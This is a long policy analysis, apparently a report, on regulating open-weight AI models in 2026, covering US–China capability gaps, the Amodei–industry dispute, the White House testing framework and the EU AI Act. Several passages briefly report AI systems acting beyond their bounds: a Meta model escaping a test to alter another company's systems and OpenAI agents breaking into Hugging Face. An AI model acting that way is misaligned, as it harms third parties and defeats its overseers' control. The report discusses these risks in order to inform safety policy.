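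Five months later, a Chinese model had partly matched Mythos Preview, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China. Their November report cites the American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and concludes that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch put the same model six to seven months behind. Both findings can be right, because the developer's concerns a single skill and Epoch's index combines several. A government worried about one kind of attack should look at the gap for that skill, which may be much shorter than the average.

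### What a few months are worth

UK AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. The defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and deliver it to everyone who uses the software.

The weak point may be getting fixes to users. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before they ship it, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. For six releases, GLM-5.3 produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about $1,000 each. A defender could spend the whole preparation period finding a flaw and then expose it by publishing the fix. Shipping fixes sooner after publishing them would help,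 and would not require a rule about weights.

A delay policy also has to cover every developer near the open frontier. If an American company holds back a model for six months and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one after two, defenders gain only two months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks is enough for vetted partners to test a model and repair some urgent problems, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment.

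Matching models by release date measures the gap on the day the open model comes out. After that, closed models keep improving until the next open release. If a developer's model is g months behind on release and its next one comes T months later, the average gap in between is:

average gap = g + T/2

If each open model is four months behind the frontier on release and a new one comes out every six months, the gap averages seven months. If a new one comes out only once a year, the gap averages ten months and reaches 16 just before each release. Slowing down releases can therefore give defenders more time even if each new model arrives just as close to the frontier. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek release models at different times, so slowing only one of them would achieve much less.

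### The letter and Amodei's reply

The signatories of the July letter first made an economic case, arguing that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers control over their own data and models. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control and modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This argument applies to frontier models as well as small ones, because a defender with an old model may be unable to stop an attacker with a new one. The signatories also argued that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model, whereas a few closed providers are single points of failure. June's restrictions on closed models had just shown how customers could lose access to them. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that analysed the dispute, added that professionals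 need open models for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing. It thought Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns were credible, but warned that limiting access could favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

The letter asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and evaluation tools. It opposes "premature restrictions" on open models and favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". It does not mention China, Kimi K3 or biological weapons.

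In his reply on the Anthropic website, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and accepted much of what the letter said about access, competition and control. He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger was the same whether or not that government published its models, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army.

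His second fear was that people would use models in cyber or biological attacks, or that models would behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they came from. To address both fears, he proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt.

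The letter and the post differ most over what should count as evidence. The signatories would wait for demonstrated harms, while Amodei would act on capabilities found in testing. Waiting works badly because released weights cannot be recalled. Testing is also limited, because whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on both the model's capabilities and how quickly the world patches its software, and testing can show only the first.

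Amodei acknowledged that testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because it would also serve China's interests. He may be right, but he was asking for China's help with testing while proposing to cut off its supply of chips. If China refuses, his plan leaves Chinese open models untested before release, which is the situation that produced the dispute.

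Almost everyone involved had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and to those who train closed ones. Fortune (2026) noted that Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent". Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Among the other signatories, DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and SpaceX owns the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

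Anthropic makes its money from closed models and faces cheaper Chinese competition. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily comply with. Amodei's proposed exemption for startups and universities partly addresses this, though a rival just above the threshold would still have to pay for testing. Amodei accepted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

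The Decoder also relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic's lobbying would be consistent with Amodei's post if it sought chip controls or penalties for distillation, but not if it sought a ban on use. These interests are good reasons to check each company's claims, but they do not make the claims false. Some of the most important claims can be checked independently, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they tested K3's safeguards.

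### What advocates of restriction wanted and what Washington did

The House committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made the most developed case for restriction. They compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen thought AI models would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

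The comparison helps show the consequences of acting late, but the technologies differ. A phone network may need its supplier for parts and updates for years, whereas a company can keep running downloaded weights if the supplier disappears or turns hostile. But Moolenaar said in a statement to Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. His claim is about the models themselves, such as hidden faults or biased behaviour, and needs evidence from tests of particular models.

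The White House reportedly preferred targeted bans on specific models to a blanket ban, but it had imposed neither by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List over the distillation allegations and had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhipu was already on the list and had still published GLM-5.3. A separate federal scheme for testing frontier models exempted open models.

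In November the administration was considering a milder measure. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to three people cited in a Reuters article carried by Hindustan Times. The aim was to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Reuters had reported in September that the government itself used an Alibaba model on one of its websites to search proposed regulations.

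The strongest binding measure was a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Chinese developers had relied on such centres to use Nvidia chips without importing them. Guidance on 1 December gave some operators already serving these customers until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, with each request decided on its merits, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

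Moonshot may be particularly affected because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all overseas access could stretch the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carried the report, also said that Moonshot was trying to rent more computing power in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. These predictions come from unnamed sources, and the delays may be shorter. But a rule about chips could slow the release of powerful open models more than any of the proposals aimed at their users.

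### Whom a ban would bind

Amodei's main objection to banning business use was that people who misuse AI are "unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong argument against a ban as a way to prevent misuse, because criminals can download K3 from any country and a rule for businesses such as Airbnb would not affect them. But the ban would stop American security teams from using K3 to check their own systems.

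A broader ban could also cover American websites and cloud providers. That might inconvenience attackers who cannot afford to buy the hardware for K3 and have to rent it. But the ban would not cover providers abroad, and smaller models need less hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up about 160 gigabytes at four bits per weight. GLM-5.3 is also better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so the model that most needs controlling would be easier to run than K3.

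The objection does not apply to the chairmen's other concern, dependence. A rule meant to keep American banks and utilities from building on models that contain hidden faults or later become expensive to replace has to reach only law-abiding companies, and most would comply. The question is then whether the danger justifies the drawbacks of a ban. A government could limit a ban to critical systems, or to models in which tests had found a specific fault, and leave a travel company free to use a cheap chatbot.

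A disclosure rule would also affect only law-abiding companies, and it would do nothing about misuse. It could help customers and officials learn where Chinese models are in use if each notice identified the model, who runs it and what data it handles. Airbnb, for example, told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that approved American providers run the few Chinese ones, with data kept separate. A notice that said only "this company uses Chinese AI" would not distinguish that arrangement from sending customers' messages to a server in China. Notices that vague would mainly embarrass companies, and Reuters reported that embarrassing them was part of the rule's purpose.

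### Attackers and defenders

Open weights help people defend computer systems. A security team can use a model to search private code for flaws and rehearse attacks. Cheap models let the team check more code, but attackers benefit from the low prices too. UK AISI estimated that one long attack simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 with the two Anthropic models it used for comparison.

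A decision on release should depend on how much attackers and defenders would each gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A bank that registers already has a better model than K3, so K3's weights add little to its defences, while a criminal who would fail the checks gains more. Defenders who cannot register, such as small firms, organisations in countries the companies do not serve, or customers who lose access when a government intervenes, have more to gain than the bank because an open model may be the only capable one available to them.

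Much of the outcome then depends on speed. Defenders have to fix every important flaw and get the fixes installed, because an attacker needs only one that is still open. A large cloud company may manage this in days, but a small clinic might take a year and be exposed for most of that time, even if the same model had helped its software supplier write the fix. The claim that openness helps both sides equally is therefore too simple for cyber operations. It is more plausible where defenders had months of earlier access and software updates automatically.

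In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House Committee on Homeland Security described the attacker's main tool as Chinese-developed, open-source security-testing software powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, open weights have played a part in the kind of harm that the letter's signatories wanted evidence of before accepting restrictions. To know the marginal risk, investigators would also have to establish whether the attacker could have done the same with older tools or by misusing a hosted model.

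The letter's argument is much weaker for biology. Amodei feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, as the best case. A model can help a programmer repair software overnight, but a vaccine must still be designed, tested on people, manufactured and distributed. A preparation period of four to seven months covers only a small part of that work.

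People who work on biological defence are also easier to identify. They work for vaccine makers, hospitals and public laboratories, so a developer could give most of them supervised access to a dangerous model without publishing it. Open weights would still help some researchers in poorer countries and some who work with confidential data. But compared with vetted access, publishing would mainly give the model to people nobody has vetted.

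This argument applies only to models that can give such help, and the public evidence on K3 does not show that it can. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, though it was too small to rule one out. A government has good reason to test K3's successors for biological capability before release. It also has good reason to treat a serious finding as grounds for withholding the weights, even if it would accept the same degree of risk in cybersecurity.

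### Distillation as a reason to restrict open weights

To distil a competitor's model, a developer has to collect a large number of its answers. Records of the model's reasoning are especially valuable. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

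Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. The accusations come from competitors, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they contributed to K3. Architecture and distillation could both have played a part. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits. A model trained on another's answers may learn little about tasks the other refuses to do. If so, distillation would spread general ability faster than hacking skill, but nobody has tested this on K3.

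Even if every accusation is true, distillation is a weak reason to restrict open weights. The extraction happens through the American company's service, before the Chinese developer decides whether to publish anything. A developer that kept its distilled model closed would have taken just as much. A general restriction on open weights would also apply to an American university that published a model trained from scratch, even though the university had taken nothing.

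Publishing a distilled model online increases the original company's loss, because everyone can then use what the developer took, and the company cannot win back lost customers by suing one competitor. This could reasonably justify heavier penalties against that developer. A government could also bar federal agencies from buying the model, and neither measure requires a rule against open weights in general.

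The two sides of the July dispute were close on distillation. The letter defended it as a common technique but accepted that unlawful extraction from closed models raises "legitimate concerns", and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Amodei said he wanted the same kind of measure. They could still disagree about which distillation to restrict, because many companies train on the outputs of other models with permission, and a careless rule would affect them too.

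Companies can also defend themselves against distillation. According to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which had been a way to draw out the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its models. Such measures appear to be having some effect. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late. The company instead released GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model.

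Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would have an effect sooner, because they interfere with the later training that developers use to refine a model between major releases. Limits on computing power would matter more for the large initial training runs behind a new flagship. How long those limits work depends on Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs close to Western performance. Both kinds of measure would slow closed Chinese models as much as open ones, and neither would show whether the next model is safe to publish.

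## The 2026 White House testing scheme and its exemption for open models

In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme through which AI companies could let the government test their most capable models before release. The agencies finished the rules in August and kept them secret. People familiar with the rules told journalists that the scheme exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

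### What the June order provides

The official text of Trump's order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is dated 2 June. Mitchell's account of the signing, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), appeared the same day, although Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) gave the signing date as 3 June. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. According to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, that version would have put models through an extended government review, and David Sacks talked Trump out of it. Trump's chief of staff and his Treasury secretary then urged him to sign a reduced version.

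The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a legal publication, noted that the order sets no deadline for answering a developer and leaves little room to contest a designation.

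Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will use it early to strengthen their defences. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with the other trusted partners, and public release may come later still. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access or the partners' early access, so a participating developer could give the government only a few days.

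The order states that this part does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for developing or publishing a model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts this with what it calls the Biden administration's "top-down" approach. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place, and the government used one that same month to impose what Tech Brew called an "abrupt export control order" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A company that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider what other action the government might take. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged later.

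The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. The order does not mention biological weapons, although the case for withholding weights is strongest there. It also does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so the exemption must come from the framework.

### The framework that companies saw in August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an unnamed White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The next day officials went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows about its contents only from people who spoke anonymously.

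Several of them told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". They also said that it excludes open models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and Ramkumar each reported the exemption separately. The exemption is very likely real, since three newsrooms reported it, though their sources may all have attended the same meetings. Ramkumar described it as covering open models made by American companies, but the difference matters little in practice because a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer for testing.

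According to Axios' sources, the company would have to store the model in a high-security environment for the review, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part or the test results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company submitted GPT-6 Astra.

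Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His argument is better, because a developer could use leaked questions to train a model to pass the test but would gain no similar advantage from learning which kinds of model the government wants to see. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The developers who would lose most if the government dropped the exemption have therefore had little chance to comment on the rules.

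### Whether the exemption has ended

Officials were already considering a change when they presented the framework. Unnamed sources told Mitchell that companies heard on 4 August that open models might be added later. On 12 August WIRED published a firmer statement from an unnamed White House official, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 relayed in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). The official expected the framework to cover open models within months and to require testing before release for those that reached the same "frontier" level as Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

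According to the same report, officials worried that the exemption created a double standard. If only closed models could earn the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to build them. But they also recognised that a test lasting up to 30 days could slow development.

The White House had given no public sign by early December 2026 that it had made the change. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage among the unknowns on 13 October. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for a separate agreement with AI companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported nothing in the announcement about open models. The White House could still have extended the unpublished framework to open models without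 telling anyone.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 may already have met part of the official's condition, since an American developer compared its ability to build exploits to that of Mythos Preview. But the scheme is voluntary, so extending it to open models would not have made Zhipu submit GLM-5.3. Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, so the White House may not yet have faced an American open model at that level.

The separate agreement could partly fill the gap. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open models. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls. They are supposed to hire the auditors by the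 end of 2026. An auditor could examine an open model before Meta published it, even if the government did not. But the accord is voluntary, no company can monitor copies that other people run, and smaller open-weight developers such as Thinking Machines did not sign.

### Reasons to leave open models out

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the scheme depends on developers' cooperation. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. If American developers of open models were the only ones to submit to testing, it could delay each of their releases by a month or more without delaying their Chinese competitors. Customers who could not wait would download a Chinese model that no American official had reviewed.

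This is a good reason to expect little from the scheme against Chinese models, but a weaker reason to exempt American ones. The government tests foreign models by other means, as it did with K3 before Moonshot published the weights. It has no similar assurance of seeing an American model whose weights go straight online. A 30-day delay is also short compared with the months-long gap between open and closed models, and it applies only to releases that might be dangerous.

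Supporters of open models also point out that anyone can inspect a published model. In *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that people can fix vulnerabilities in open models because they can see them. The government can inspect these models too, without asking permission or signing a confidentiality agreement. It could run its classified benchmark on any model it downloaded, because the order's instruction to assess "AI models" is not limited to closed ones.

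Inspection after release works well for ordinary flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code, because researchers can report them and the developer can publish a better version. It comes too late for a dangerous ability, because the people who want that ability will keep the old version.

Small developers have the most sympathetic complaint, because they would have to pay for secure storage and access logs, and a startup may run short of money while it waits. Fortune reported in August 2026 that smaller laboratories were unhappy about rules they could not read. But the cost depends mainly on where the government sets the threshold. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and a company that can train a Mythos-level model can probably afford some testing.

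The harder case is a small company that adapts another developer's published frontier model. Its product might score above the threshold even though the company spent very little on it. Testing every such adaptation would cost a lot and prevent little, because the original is already public. A workable rule would require testing the original model before release, and testing an adaptation only if it added a substantial dangerous ability.

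Delay can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models, according to a technology executive quoted by Cybernews. Hugging Face used models that were already out, so the incident shows the value of having open models available but not that the next one needs to be released a month sooner.

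### MacCarthy's case for including them

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the fullest argument against the exemption. He agreed that banning open models in general would be "a terrible idea". But he thought any reason for supervising the safety of closed models applied equally to open ones, because publishing the weights is a separate business decision that does not remove the risk.

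MacCarthy's best example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet through a contractor's mistake during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after it had put the model on sale. It was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in exempting the new model from the same tests just because people could download it. Such accidents can happen to customers who don't want to misuse the model, however they get it.

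The argument is stronger because published weights cannot be recalled, although MacCarthy did not rely on this point. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a test would catch the danger 80% of the time, and the developer would withhold a model that failed. A dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm if nobody intervened. If the model is closed and the developer can stop the misuse after a tenth of that harm, testing before release prevents an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $4 million. If the weights are public and nobody can stop the misuse, the same test prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $40 million. The figures are invented, but the test prevents more harm for the open model whenever a company could have limited the harm from a closed one.

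The calculation also assumes that somebody acts on the result. MacCarthy wanted a ban on models that fail, open or closed, and hoped Congress would make the reviews mandatory. Amodei has also called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models. MacCarthy responded to the objection that criminals would ignore a ban by saying that they usually get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, both of which American law can reach. A ban would still miss private copies and servers abroad, so it would work far better on an American model that failed before anyone had published it.

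He also thought that testing every model sold in the United States would give Washington something to bargain with in safety talks with China. The threat of losing American customers might persuade a company that sells hosted access, but it is less persuasive to one that gives its weights away, as Alibaba does to Airbnb.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise that gives companies a reason to accept testing. Leading laboratories would be protected from antitrust law when they cooperated against security threats and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would produce more open models, though the institute admits that few models may be both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

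### Testing safeguards and testing capability

A common explanation for the exemption is that testing open models would be pointless, which is true for one kind of test but not another. Tech Brew wrote that a government safety review is "pretty toothless" because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

A safeguard test measures whether a model, as the developer ships it, refuses a dangerous request or whether a filter catches it. Most attackers using a closed model will face that shipped version. Businesses and casual users will also run the shipped version of an open model, so testing it has some value against accidents and careless misuse. But the test is of almost no use for judging what a competent attacker could do with an open model, because the attacker will remove the refusals first.

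A capability test measures what a model can do once evaluators have removed its safeguards, for example whether it can take over a simulated network, so the result still holds if an attacker removes them later. If the model succeeds, anyone who downloads it will have that ability. If it fails, the evaluators still have to check whether further training would let it succeed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

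The order calls for a benchmark of cyber capabilities, so its central test measures what a model can do. That test is more important when safeguards can be removed, because the government needs to know what the model can do without them. The objection that safeguards are removable would be serious if the government planned only to check whether models refuse harmful requests.

MacCarthy instead answered the objection by arguing that people can also strip closed models of their safety features, through distillation or fine-tuning, so the possibility is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is true of developers' duties but does not justify a safeguard test. A closed model's provider can stop offering fine-tuning, and distillation produces a new model that may lack some of the original's capabilities. His conclusion is easier to defend with a capability test.

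### One model released in two ways

Suppose an American company finishes a model that can break into well-defended networks, and that the NSA would count it as covered if it were closed. If the company sells the model as a closed product, it gives the government the full 30 days, even if testing takes only ten, and then lets trusted partners use it for another 30 days before the public launch. (The order does not set the length of the partner stage.) If the company releases the model openly, it uses the reported exemption and publishes the weights at once.

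| | Closed product | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| When the government gets the model | 60 days before the public | The same day as the public |
| When it knows the test result | 50 days before the public gets access | 10 days after |
| What it can do before release | Start repairs, warn critical services, ask the company to wait or strengthen safeguards | Nothing specific to this model, unless the company volunteers it |
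| What it learns after release | Misuse that the company detects and reports | Misuse that victims or investigators discover |
| What it can do after release | Ask the company to block users or withdraw the model, or use existing legal powers | Warn defenders, speed up repairs, press websites and cloud companies to remove it |

Under the exemption, the government learns about the same model 60 days later. Under the closed plan, agencies could spend 50 days looking for the flaws the model exploits and distributing fixes through the order's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Under the open plan, attackers could have a ten-day head start on the agencies.

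The government would also lose control over who gets the model first. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, an article on the Greek news site enikos.gr, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1. Officials could make this request only because the companies still controlled access, whereas an open release reaches British evaluators and foreign intelligence services at the same time.

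If the White House extended the framework as its official predicted, the open release could follow the same schedule as the closed product until launch day. The government would know the test result 50 days before launch and could start repairs. It could ask the company to offer the model only as a hosted service, but the order would give it no power to require this. The company could still publish the weights, leaving the government only the options in the right-hand column.

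Many developers sell hosted access to a model first and publish its weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. Under the reported definition, an American company that did the same could call its model open from the start and skip the review, even though the model would be closed for several weeks. The government could close this gap by reviewing every model above the threshold before anyone outside the company used it, and by asking for another test, on a version without safeguards, if the company later decided to publish the weights.

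## The EU AI Act and US state laws: where an open-source exemption ends

The European Union regulates powerful open models by law, whereas the US federal testing scheme is voluntary and reportedly leaves them out. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork but not from safety duties, and the exemption does not cover the most capable models. California and New York regulate frontier developers without a general exemption for open weights, though their laws start at ten times the training compute at which the EU exemption ends.

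### Duties that an open-source developer escapes

The Act's rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test but can only do one job, such as transcribing speech, is outside the rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

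| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Qualifying open-source models | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
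| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already supplied much of what the documentation would contain. The weights don't show what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so the two duties about training content still apply. The developer must also cooperate with the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

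Universities may also be exempt on other grounds. The Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, and its duties apply only to a model supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the model is free. A university that keeps a model in its own laboratory is therefore exempt. One that posts the weights on Hugging Face is less clearly exempt, because the Commission gives uploading to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes full or partial exemptions for models developed for research.

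The Commission's compute threshold also exempts many academics. While drafting the guidelines, the Commission dropped several models below 10²³ operations from its examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It then raised the threshold, which exempts small academic models without anyone having to decide who counts as an academic.

### Conditions on licences and disclosure

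To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain the model free of charge, use it, modify it and redistribute it. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The newer Chinese licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms would therefore probably not qualify, even though anyone can download the weights.

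The Commission allows some restrictions for safety. A licence may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to the public, provided the limits are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A developer may also verify the identity of people who download the model, provided the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But recipients must be free to redistribute the model, so the check would cover only people who download it directly from the developer.

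The developer must not make money from access to the model. A model is disqualified if its developer charges businesses while letting academics use it free, or offers it only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements. Optional paid services are allowed, so Thinking Machines could probably sell fine-tuning alongside free weights without losing the exemption on that ground. Posting a model in an open repository does not by itself count as monetisation, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

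The developer also has to publish the weights, the architecture and information about use, including what the model can and cannot do and how to integrate it into other software. The developer does not have to publish the training data or code, so the Act's test requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025), written before the guidelines came out, warned that both a strict and a loose definition of "open source" would cause problems. If the definition required developers to release training data, most well-known open-weight models would lose the exemption, which might discourage their release. If it required only the weights, capable and risky models might escape scrutiny. The Commission chose the looser definition on data and a strict one on licences. Whether risky models escape scrutiny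 now depends mainly on how well the Act identifies systemic risk.

### Systemic risk and the presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer of a model with systemic risk must meet every duty in the table, whatever the licence. The exemption is based on transparency, which does little to make a dangerous model safe. For example, publishing a model's architecture does not protect a hospital from someone using the model to attack it.

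The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The total includes compute used for the main training run, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate computing power in advance, the notice may be due before training has finished. Early notice is particularly valuable for open models because the Commission can learn of a model before anyone has downloaded it.

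A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer must prove this and can submit test results, including forecasts for a model still in training. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, because it treats them as a way to manage the risk. This approach makes sense for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

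The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

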